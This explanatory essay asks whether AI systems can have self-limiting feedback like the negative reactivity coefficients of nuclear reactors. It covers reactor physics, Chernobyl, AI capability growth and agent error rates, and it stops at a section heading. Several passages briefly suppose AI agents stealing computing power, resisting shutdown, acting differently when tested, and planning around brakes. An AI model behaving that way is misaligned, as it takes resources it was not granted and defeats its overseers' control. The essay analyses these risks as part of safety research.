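# Whether AI systems admit self-limiting feedback like the negative reactivity coefficients of nuclear reactors

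## What is a negative reactivity coefficient, and when does it protect a reactor?

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting heavy atoms in a chain reaction, and in most power reactors that reaction weakens as the core gets hotter. Engineers measure this effect with the temperature coefficient of reactivity. When the coefficient is negative, a surge in power heats the core, which slows the reaction and levels off the surge before any operator or safety system acts. People who ask whether an AI system could have a built-in brake often have this property in mind, though it does less than the word "brake" suggests. A negative coefficient steadies a reactor against disturbances of limited size and speed, but it does not shut the reactor down.

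### Counting neutrons

Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus, usually uranium-235, after it absorbs a neutron. The split releases energy and two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei, though many never do. The US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, a training text for staff at the department's nuclear facilities, traces 1,000 neutrons through one generation. A few extra fissions by fast neutrons raise the count to 1,040, and 140 of these leak out of the core. The other 900 slow down by colliding with light nuclei in the moderator, which in most power reactors is ordinary water. As they slow, 180 are absorbed by uranium-238, which makes up most of the fuel and usually absorbs such neutrons without splitting. Another 100 leak out after slowing down, and materials other than fuel absorb 125. The fuel absorbs the remaining 495, and the fissions they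 cause produce 1,000 new neutrons, so the next generation is the same size as the last.

The multiplication factor, k, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reactor is critical, the engineering term for running steadily. The neutron population grows when k is above 1 and dies away when k is below 1. The ratio compounds, so at k = 1.002 a population of 1,000 neutrons becomes 1,105 after 50 generations.

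Reactivity restates k as a distance from the steady state:

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity is zero in a critical reactor, positive in one whose power is rising and negative in one whose power is falling. The values are small, so engineers measure them in pcm, or hundred-thousandths. A k of 1.002 corresponds to about 200 pcm.

How dangerous 200 pcm is depends on how long a neutron generation lasts. More than 99 percent of the neutrons are prompt, meaning they are released at the moment of fission. In a worked example from another Department of Energy text, *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a prompt generation takes 50 millionths of a second, so 50 generations take 2.5 thousandths of a second. The remaining neutrons are delayed, because they come from fission products that decay some time after the fission. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons*, from the same handbook, lists six groups of these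 fission products for uranium-235, with half-lives from 0.23 to 55.7 seconds. Together they supply 0.65 percent of the neutrons.

Delayed neutrons make reactors controllable, though they are only 0.65 percent of the total. Their average delay is about 12.5 seconds, which raises the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds (0.65 percent of 12.5), some 1,600 times longer than for prompt neutrons alone. On prompt neutrons alone, the power of a reactor with 100 pcm of excess reactivity and no feedback would grow several hundred million times over in one second. With delayed neutrons, it takes tens of seconds to double, which leaves time for a person or a motor to move a control rod.

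The protection holds only while the chain reaction depends on delayed neutrons to keep going. Once reactivity passes 0.65 percent, or 650 pcm, which engineers call prompt critical, the prompt neutrons alone can sustain growth, and power rises on the prompt timescale. A well-used uranium core has a smaller margin than a fresh one because plutonium-239, which builds up as the core runs, yields only 0.21 percent delayed neutrons.

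### How heat removes reactivity

A reactivity coefficient is the change in reactivity per unit change in some condition of the core. The temperature coefficient is measured in pcm per degree. When it is negative, heating reduces reactivity and cooling increases it. In a Department of Energy exercise, a coefficient of −8.2 pcm per degree Fahrenheit means that a 5-degree drop adds 41 pcm of reactivity.

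Two effects account for most of the coefficient in a water-cooled reactor. One, the Doppler effect, occurs in the fuel. Uranium-238 captures neutrons very strongly at certain sharply defined energies, called resonances, and the important ones lie between about 6 and 200 electronvolts. Neutrons must pass through this range as they slow down in the moderator. Whether a nucleus captures a neutron depends on their relative speed. In hot fuel the nuclei vibrate harder, some towards the neutron and some away from it, so some can capture a neutron whose energy would otherwise have just missed a resonance. This makes the resonance wider and lower. The fuel captures more neutrons overall, because the wider resonance covers more energies, while the lower peak makes little difference where the uranium was already capturing nearly every neutron. Fewer neutrons then reach the low energies at which uranium-235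 splits readily, and k falls.

The other effect comes from the water, which expands as it heats and leaves fewer hydrogen nuclei between the fuel rods to slow the neutrons down. The neutrons then spend longer at energies where uranium-238 can capture them, and more of them leak out of the core. Both changes lower k, but the thinner water also absorbs fewer neutrons itself, which raises k. Which effect is larger depends on how much water the core holds for each unit of fuel. If a designer adds water to a dry core, k rises to a peak and then falls. A core with less water than it would have at the peak is under-moderated, and heating it lowers k. A core with more is over-moderated, and heating it raises k towards the peak, which raises power and heats the water further. Designers of water-cooled reactors therefore choose the under-moderated side, although it takes more fissile material to keep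 the core critical.

*A simple model to show the effect of counter-reactions* (Reuss and Mercier, 2023) gives a fuel coefficient of about −3 pcm per degree Celsius for a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. The water coefficient is about −5 when the fuel is fresh and −60 by the time it is due for replacement. This change is mostly due to boron, which operators dissolve in the water to absorb surplus neutrons early on and dilute as the fuel burns. When water rich in boron expands, some boron leaves the core along with the moderator, and the effects of the two losses on reactivity partly cancel.

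### What happens after someone adds 100 pcm

Suppose an operator raises the control rods a little, adding 100 pcm of reactivity to a steady reactor, and the only feedback is the fuel coefficient of −3 pcm per kelvin. Power rises and the fuel warms. Each kelvin of warming removes 3 pcm, so a rise of about 33 kelvin cancels the added reactivity. With reactivity back at zero, the reactor settles at a constant power, higher than before and with hotter fuel, until something else changes.

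Reuss and Mercier put this into two equations:

dn/dt = ρn/τ

dρ/dt = −α · dn/dt

Here n is power as a fraction of full power and τ is the average generation time, about 0.08 seconds once it includes the delayed neutrons. The constant α is the reactivity that an operator must add to take the reactor from zero to full power against its own feedback. It is about 1,300 pcm with fresh fuel and 1,900 pcm near the end of the fuel's use. Whatever path it takes, power ends at its starting value plus ρ₀/α, where ρ₀ is the reactivity added. A fresh core running at 10 percent of full power that receives 100 pcm ends at 17.7 percent, and an old one at 15.3 percent. The fresh core's result agrees with the simpler sum above, since fuel warms by roughly 430 degrees between zero and full power, and 7.7 percent of 430 is 33. Power rises slowly, and by the model's formula the fresh core reaches 17 percent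 after about 100 seconds.

If the operator instead removes 100 pcm from the same core at 10 percent power, the falling temperature gives reactivity back until power steadies at 2.3 percent, so the reactor is still running. To stop it, the operator has to remove more reactivity than the feedback can return, which by the same formula means over 130 pcm from 10 percent power and over 1,300 pcm from full power. Garland (2002), in *Reactor Physics*, a set of lecture notes from McMaster University in Canada, points out that a reactor with a negative coefficient resists a wanted reduction in power just as it resists an unwanted increase. Garland thinks resistance to a reduction is probably the lesser danger, which seems right, and attributes the difficulty more to the coefficient's size than to its sign.

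### What American law requires

In the United States, prompt negative feedback is a licensing requirement. Criterion 11 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*, "Reactor inherent protection", requires that across the range of power operation, the net effect of prompt inherent nuclear feedback in the core and its coolant systems "tends to compensate for a rapid increase in reactivity".

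The word "inherent" rules out credit for control rods, pumps and instruments. "Prompt" emphasises the Doppler effect, because the fuel heats at once while its heat takes some seconds to reach the water. "Net" allows an individual contribution to be positive as long as others outweigh it. "Tends to compensate" does not require the feedback to cancel every disturbance, let alone shut the reactor down. Other equipment handles shutdown through a trip, in which the control rods drop in after a sensor or a person detects that some threshold has been crossed. A trip is a separate line of defence with its own requirements.

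The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* still listed Criterion 11 when checked in late August 2026, but the criterion's standing may change. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, proposed a 553-page overhaul of its rules in mid-2026. Under the commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, an applicant could depart from any of the general design criteria by justifying the departure in the application, without a formal exemption. The commission says its review of the justification would stay the same. The proposal was not yet final in late October, when the commission completed a separate rule on the use of government test data. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*,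 described that rule as the first major change to the commission's reactor regulations under the executive order that prompted both.

### The sign is a design choice

The physics of fission does not guarantee a negative coefficient. The Doppler effect depends on uranium-238, and some calculations find that it turns slightly positive in fuel enriched beyond about 30 percent uranium-235. Designers can also strengthen the feedback. The fuel of the TRIGA research reactor contains zirconium hydride, whose moderating hydrogen heats up together with the uranium, making the response large and immediate.

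The RBMK, the Soviet reactor type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, has the opposite design. Graphite slows the neutrons, so the cooling water does little to slow them but still absorbs some. When the water boils away, fewer neutrons are absorbed while the graphite continues to slow them, and reactivity rises. Engineers call this a positive void effect, after the steam spaces, or voids, in the water. *Technical note* (Mercier and Borysenko, 2023) compares a Doppler effect of about −1,000 pcm at full power with a void effect that could reach +2,500 pcm just before the accident.

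The reactor could still be stable at times despite those two figures. The +2,500 pcm is for the loss of all the water, and in normal operation only part of it turns to steam. Mercier and Borysenko calculated both effects at twenty power levels, measuring reactivity relative to a core that is just critical at zero power. Five of the levels show the pattern.

| Thermal power (MW) | Coolant effect (pcm) | Doppler effect (pcm) | Net reactivity (pcm) | Change per extra MW (pcm) |
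|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | +117 | −50 | +67 | +0.42 |
| 640 | +339 | −200 | +139 | +0.06 |
| 800 | +388 | −250 | +138 | −0.01 |
| 1,600 | +546 | −500 | +46 | −0.17 |
| 3,200 | +685 | −1,000 | −315 | −0.26 |

The last column is the power coefficient, which adds up all the feedbacks from a change in power. It is positive below about 762 MW and negative above. At low power, the first steam has a large effect on coolant density. Each further addition of steam has a smaller effect, while the Doppler effect keeps growing steadily with power and eventually outweighs the effect of the steam.

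Below the crossing point at 762 MW, no steady state is stable without constant adjustment of the control rods. A slight excess of reactivity sends the reactor up past 762 MW to a new level, and a slight shortage sends it down to zero. A core that starts at lower power can even end at higher power. By the table's values, an extra 25 pcm takes a core at 160 MW to roughly 1,600 MW, but a core at 384 MW only to about 1,300 MW. The model treats the whole core as a single point and simplifies the behaviour of the steam. Mercier and Borysenko offer it as a qualitative picture, so 762 MW is not a precise boundary, and the change of sign matters more than its exact location.

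Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test that ended in the Chernobyl accident, later wrote that the plant's safety department measured the reactivity coefficient near full power, where it was negative, and that operators used those results in their daily work. But before the explosion the reactor was running at about 200 MW, far below full power. Mercier and Borysenko count the reactor's instability at low power as one of several causes of the accident.

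### Where the protection runs out

Even a coefficient that is negative everywhere protects a reactor only if its feedback acts quickly enough to counter the disturbance. In a rod ejection accident, coolant pressure blows a control rod out of the core in around a tenth of a second. Feedback through the water arrives too late, and only the Doppler effect can respond in time. Delayed feedback can also make power oscillate. In a boiling water reactor, steam bubbles take time to travel up through the core, so their effect on reactivity lags behind the power that produced them. If the lag is long enough and the effect strong enough, each correction overshoots and power swings up and down. Criterion 12 in the American list deals with suppressing such oscillations.

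The size of the coefficient also matters, because the feedback works by letting the core get hotter. At −3 pcm per kelvin, the core must heat up by 33 kelvin to cancel each 100 pcm of added reactivity, and by more than 800 kelvin to cancel the RBMK's 2,500 pcm. The fuel and its metal cladding have to survive the temperature at which the feedback cancels the added reactivity. A more negative coefficient would keep the temperature rise smaller, but it would make sudden cooling more hazardous, because cooling adds reactivity. When a main steam pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor, the water returning to the core cools quickly. With a water coefficient of −60 pcm per degree, a 20-degree drop adds 1,200 pcm, nearly twice the delayed-neutron margin, unless warmer fuel or inserted control rods offset it. Plants therefore limit how negative the coefficient may be, typically to about −80 pcm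 per degree.

Garland points out that a reactor that corrects small disturbances by itself also hides them, so a fault can grow behind a steady power reading until the feedback can no longer absorb it. This is one reason to check the feedback. Argonne National Laboratory's *Inherent Safety Response* gives the usual argument for designs that depend on natural laws governing heat, fluid flow and neutrons, which is that they have no electromechanical parts to fail. It then argues for regular tests throughout a plant's life, since manufacturing errors and slow changes can alter how the finished reactor responds. Argonne's method is to make small changes to flow, temperature and rod position during normal operation, then use the plant's response to estimate how close a serious upset would bring it to its safety limits.

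Finally, reactivity coefficients do not affect decay heat. Fission fragments are radioactive and keep releasing energy after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown they give off roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's previous power, or about 200 MW for a 3,200 MW core, and this output falls over hours and days. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three operating reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then disabled their cooling, and decay heat melted all three cores.

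## What would count as the same kind of feedback in an AI system?

Comparisons between thinking machines and nuclear reactors date from the early years of computing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) likened an ordinary computer to an atomic pile, the early name for a reactor, that is below critical size. An idea fed into the computer, like a neutron entering the pile from outside, causes a disturbance that dies away. In a big enough pile, the disturbance would grow until it destroyed the pile. Turing wondered whether anything similar happens in minds, and whether it could happen in machines. His question was about growth, which is also the emphasis of the best-developed later version of the comparison.

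### Chicago Pile-1

That version comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. He started from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even cleverer one. Yudkowsky argues that whether this process runs away depends on the return on reinvested thinking, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by applying its latest improvement to itself. He compared this return to a reactor's multiplication factor, k. If it is below 1, the gains die out. If it is slightly above 1, they compound steadily, as the world economy does. If it is far above 1 and the AI can also reinvest quickly, they explode.

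His illustration was Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. On 2 December 1942 the team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Fermi then had the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold. The multiplication factor was 1.0006, but only 0.9946 for prompt neutrons alone, so the count could not have grown without delayed neutrons. If prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

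The levelling off after the earlier pulls looks like a built-in brake, but heat had nothing to do with it. The pile reached only about half a watt, far too little to warm some 375 tonnes of graphite and uranium. Below k = 1, every stray neutron starts a chain that dies out, so a steady supply of stray neutrons gives a steady count. Each one leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, which is 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. The curve flattens although nothing is pushing back. A flattening curve in AI progress is therefore weak evidence of self-limiting feedback. A negative coefficient means that k itself falls as the core heats up, whereas Yudkowsky's three cases mostly concern how big k is. (His argument for the fizzle does include one reason for k to fall, which is that the easy discoveries run out first.)

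Chicago Pile-1 had no containment building or metal vessel, and it stood in the middle of a major city. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that it was safe because Fermi understood the process. He knew about delayed neutrons and knew that a further 0.65 percent would take the pile to prompt criticality, and he stopped well short. Self-limiting feedback did not protect the city, because at half a watt the pile was too cool for its temperature coefficient to matter. Another hour would have allowed thirty more doublings, enough on paper to pass 500 megawatts, but the pile would have been hot enough for the coefficient to matter long before that. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a reactor steadies itself only if its builders knew enough to under-moderate it, and they think nobody understands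 AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood chain reactions.

This is a good argument against assuming that AI systems will have self-limiting feedback by default. It is a weaker argument that no such feedback exists, because uranium-238 captures more neutrons as it heats up whether or not anyone knows why. They have a better reply to the claim that every growth process must eventually hit a limit. A bullet has a maximum speed but still pierces skin, so a limit can be too high to prevent harm.

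Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson from reactor history in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. In their account, early reactors had inherent weaknesses, which engineers tried to contain by adding safety devices. After Chernobyl showed that these devices could fail, engineers turned to inherently safe designs. Aydin and colleagues think AI is still at the stage of added devices, since developers train a model on a huge body of text and only then adjust its behaviour. They would build values into the training text from the start, for instance by rewriting documents as the experiences of a single first-person narrator. They hope this would make skills and values hard to separate.

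The history is somewhat oversimplified. The United States adopted Criterion 11, its rule on inherent feedback, in 1971, fifteen years before Chernobyl, and plants still rely on added devices as well. More importantly, a safeguard can be inherent without being self-limiting. A reactor's steel vessel, for example, is part of the design but does nothing to slow the chain reaction. Similarly, a model that absorbed good values from the start of training might well be safer, but nothing in the proposal makes those values restrain it more strongly as it becomes more capable.

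### Three quantities that might limit themselves

At least three things in AI could grow dangerously, and a brake on one may do nothing to the others.

One is an agent's activity within a single run. An AI agent is a model running in a loop. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. This activity is easy to count, in steps taken or money spent, and it lasts minutes or days. Turing's picture of an idea that either dies away or keeps going fits this kind of activity.

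Another candidate is the agent's drive to keep running and gather resources. An agent can have this drive without showing it in any particular run. Yudkowsky argues on economic grounds that a roughly rational agent buys resources where they are cheapest, invests where returns are highest, and tries to get around any obstacle unless its preferences forbid it. For some agents, stealing poorly defended computing power could be a sensible investment. The drive has no agreed unit, and researchers have to infer it from what agents choose.

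Feedback could also act on capability from one generation of models to the next, which Yudkowsky's k describes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the speed-up does not show that AI was accelerating its own development. But if self-limiting feedback was acting on progress in those years, something else outweighed it.

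An agent that always halted within an hour could still help its developer train a stronger successor. Even if new generations of agents stopped improving on earlier ones, an existing agent could still resist shutdown.

### Five tests

The wording of Criterion 11 supplies most of what a candidate needs. It covers the *net* effect of *prompt*, *inherent* feedback that *compensates* for a rapid increase across the *operating range*. An effect in an AI system is the same kind of feedback if it passes five tests:

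1. It opposes the dangerous quantity, and opposes it more as that quantity grows.
2. The quantity itself causes the effect, with no sensor or decision in between.
3. It acts faster than the danger grows.
4. It outweighs the positive feedback over the whole range in which the system operates.
5. Neither the system nor its owner can cheaply remove it.

An effect can easily pass the test of opposition by opposing the wrong quantity. For example, it may oppose usefulness rather than danger, leaving an agent less useful but just as able to do harm.

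How quickly the feedback must act depends on how the AI grows. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains at once, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers. An AI that had to wait for new chip factories would be more like a reactor running on delayed neutrons. Feedback that worked by limiting the supply of chips might act soon enough to restrain this slower growth, but too late to restrain the faster kind.

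The RBMK shows why the whole range matters, since its coefficient was negative near full power but positive at the low power where the accident began. The problem is harder for AI developers. Reactor engineers can measure a coefficient at many power levels in the same core, but a model more capable than every earlier one is outside the range anyone has tested.

Criterion 11 has no equivalent of the test of removal. Uranium cannot redesign itself, and a plant owner who wanted a different coefficient would need different fuel or a different core, as well as a regulator's approval. An AI developer can retrain a model or change the software around it far more easily. Somebody can remove almost any brake at some cost, so the cost matters. Under-moderated cores need extra fissile material, so reactor owners pay a small safety tax, which the law requires them to keep paying. If an AI brake has a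 large safety tax and no law requires it, its owner has a reason to remove it.

### Caps, trips and human brakes

People often describe other kinds of limit as built-in brakes. The tests separate them.

| Kind of limit | Everyday example | How it works | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-limiting feedback | Air resistance on a cyclist coasting downhill | Drag rises with speed until it balances the pull of the slope | Passes all five in ordinary riding |
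| Cap | A prepaid phone card | Calls go through as normal until the credit runs out | Nothing pushes back below the ceiling |
| Trip | A household circuit breaker | A mechanism detects too much current and cuts the circuit | Depends on a sensor and a threshold |
| Human brake | A driving instructor's second pedal | The instructor sees danger and presses | Depends on a decision, at human speed |

Air resistance is limited in the same way as a reactor's feedback, because it holds the bicycle at a steady speed but does not stop it. A rider can go faster by crouching but cannot get rid of the air.

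A self-limiting effect is not always the safest choice. A circuit breaker stops the current completely, whereas drag cannot bring a bicycle to a complete stop. But self-limiting effects and protective devices fail in different ways, and American law treats them separately. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare list both Criterion 11, which covers inherent feedback, and Criterion 20, which requires a protection system that automatically starts the appropriate equipment.

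*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay on an online forum, uses control theory to argue that humans should act as a brake on AI. A closed-loop system takes its outputs back in as inputs, so it can adjust to the results of its actions, while an open-loop system cannot. Someone has to step in to improve an open-loop AI, which gives that person a chance to object. The essay therefore favours a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, and guesses that this would make people perhaps 20 percent safer. It also concedes that two open-loop systems can combine into a closed one, and that a model with fixed internal settings can still change its behaviour through its memory. A further difficulty is that self-limiting feedback is itself a closed loop, so a rule that minimised every kind of feedback would remove the helpful kind too.

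### Objections to the analogy

AI has no obvious equivalent of a reactor core's temperature. The nearest candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a shared measure for AI developers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Such a limit would be a cap, because developers would set it by agreement and it would not slow progress below that level.

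Even as a measure of capability, perplexity misses a great deal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have about the same pretraining result but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan's figures show that GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3 but a lower capability score, 137, so a limit based on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

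Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at their frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. Comparing perplexity across companies is also awkward. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic cuts text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per piece without making its models any better.

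Several measures can still be workable, as they are in reactors. Fuel temperature, water temperature and steam each have their own coefficient, but engineers can express them all in the same unit of reactivity and add them up. AI researchers have no such common unit, and they do not always have a dependable scale even for a single measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four metrics, one of which is the time horizon at which agents succeed half the time. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of that horizon, which makes progress roughly a straight line, whereas in plain hours the same progress curves steeply upwards. Whether each gain is smaller than the last can therefore depend on the scale chosen. The problem is much milder for quantities with natural units, such as steps in a run or dollars spent.

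A second objection is that nobody has a theory that predicts AI capabilities the way physics predicts a reactor's behavior. Fermi predicted what would happen when the control rod was pulled out the last twelve inches. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" in a particular range of perplexity, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values. Even a good theory can fail. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that the Castle Bravo bomb test gave three times the expected yield because its designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7 was inert.

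Still, engineers can measure a coefficient without deriving it from theory, by slightly disturbing a running reactor and recording its response. Researchers could do something similar by giving an agent more time or resources and checking whether its activity falls. The results would hold only for the range they tested, and perhaps not even there, because an agent, unlike uranium, may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are under evaluation.

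That difference leads to the most serious objection, that a reactor does not plan. Yudkowsky raised it himself when he wrote that uranium bricks do not try to push the control rod back out. In a footnote to his paper, he also says that he intends no argument by analogy. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) apply more than 100 risk strategies from nuclear and other engineering to language models and give adaptive adversaries their own category. They think engineers must increasingly treat the models themselves as possible adversaries. An effect that would hold back a passive system may do little against one that can look for a way around it.

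A brake can fail this way even if the AI does no scheming, because its developers can plan around the brake. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan warned that developers could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without weakening the model. He also expected a limit on pretraining alone to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers the riskier stage.

These objections mean we can't infer that AI probably has this property because reactors do, but the tests are still usable. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reaches a similar view of nuclear comparisons in policy after reviewing 43 works that use them. Critics object that AI is general-purpose software, largely in private hands and hard to detect. Hatz replies that a comparison can still supply exact concepts, and that finding out why something will not transfer is useful. Anyone can check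 whether an effect needs a sensor, or who could switch it off, without measuring intelligence. Finding out whether the effect is strong and fast enough takes measurement, which is most feasible for a single agent's run, where researchers can count the steps.

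## Do computation and training wear a system down as it does more?

Every computation turns electricity into heat, and every extra step in a long run gives an AI agent another chance to make a mistake. Either effect might increasingly limit a system as it does more, the way warming fuel limits a reactor. Training might also limit a system, because a model can get worse when developers train it on its own output or push it too hard towards a flawed measure of success. These effects are all real, but they mostly make a system less useful without making it much less dangerous, and the tendency to make errors fades as models improve.

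### Heat

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat:

E = k_B · T · ln 2

T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of recent years, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at best. One operation then uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough to erase some 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. This comparison slightly overstates the chip's inefficiency, because one operation erases many bits along the way. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also counted losses in wiring and idle transistors, and estimated that conventional chips could still become about 200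 times more efficient.

Landauer's minimum, the least energy needed to erase a bit, rises with temperature, so in principle computation takes more energy on a hotter chip. But warming a chip from 300 to 360 kelvin raises the minimum by only a fifth, and the minimum is a negligible share of the energy the chip uses.

A much larger effect works in the opposite direction. A switched-off transistor leaks a little current, and this leakage grows roughly exponentially with temperature, because more electrons in hot silicon have enough energy to cross the barrier that should block them. Leakage heats the chip, which increases leakage, so silicon's own temperature feedback is positive. Suppose a chip leaks 100 watts, its leakage doubles every 25 degrees, and its cooler lets it warm by 0.09 degrees for each extra watt. One degree of warming then adds 2.8 watts of leakage, which warms the chip by another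 quarter of a degree, and so on. The total comes to 1.33 degrees, by the same 1/(1 − k) sum that gives the neutron count in a pile below criticality. If the cooler let the chip warm slightly more than four times as much per watt, the sum would grow without limit, and the chip would keep heating until something intervened or it burned out.

Manufacturers reverse it with firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The firmware reads temperature sensors and lowers the clock speed and voltage when the chip gets too hot. Switching power varies with the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so lowering both by 10 percent reduces switching power by 27 percent. This throttling keeps the chip's temperature fairly steady, but it depends on a sensor and a threshold, and an owner can postpone it by buying a better cooler.

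A better sensor would not help much, because the heat a chip gives off has little to do with how dangerous its work is. Helping to write malware produces about as much heat as translating recipes. Throttling also delays answers without changing them, and an agent's work can often move to a cooler machine.

### A constant chance of failing

Errors are a better candidate, because they depend on what the agent is doing. Most of the evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each agent a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs, so the horizon is a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can keep running. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several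 times faster than people.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a very simple rule could explain METR's results. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's length:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50 percent horizon. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 64-hour task about 6 percent of the time, since 0.5⁴ is 0.0625. Similarly, an agent that can do a day's work half the time would finish a two-day job only a quarter of the time. This may be because a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them means failing the whole task.

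This damping is weaker than a reactor coefficient because it doesn't strengthen as the run goes on. The 16-hour agent has about a 4 percent chance of failing in its first hour and the same chance in its fortieth, if it gets that far. The run usually ends anyway, as a chain of neutrons does in a pile below criticality.

The damping also weakens as agents become more capable. An agent with a 64-hour horizon completes the 64-hour task half the time, and its chance of failing in any hour drops to about 1 percent. Reaching that horizon takes two doublings. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. At the newer rate, two doublings would take under nine months. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, gave a recent doubling time of three and a half months, with a slowdown expected in 2026 or 2027.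 ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small improvements in accuracy are enough to produce this growth. If every step must succeed, an agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9 percent right has an even chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, the second agent would score only 0.9 percentage points higher.

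### Checking the rule against the 80 percent horizon

METR also reports the length of task at which it predicts 80 percent success. Under a constant failure rate, this should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes and the 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5, released a few months later, as 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

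Ord has since given up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how things fail over time:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

In this formula, k is a shape parameter unrelated to neutrons. The failure rate stays constant during a task if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. METR fits a different curve, with slope β. A formula in a technical note from METR (2026) gives a slope of about 0.8 from GPT-5's two horizons. The two curves differ considerably on long tasks.

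| Curve | 80 percent horizon as a share of the 50 percent horizon | Success on a task four times the 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 6% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 0.15 | 20% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (people) | 0.05 | 31% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 (GPT-5) | 0.18 | 25% |

If either of the better-fitting curves is right, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes a 64-hour task 20 or 25 percent of the time, depending on the curve, so errors limit long tasks much less than they would at a constant failure rate. Ord notes that the curve's shape hardly changed as models improved over the years, while the overall failure rate fell at every point in the task. He also warns that the two curves give horizons for 99 percent reliability that differ by a factor of 20, and that the data are not enough to choose between them.

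### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

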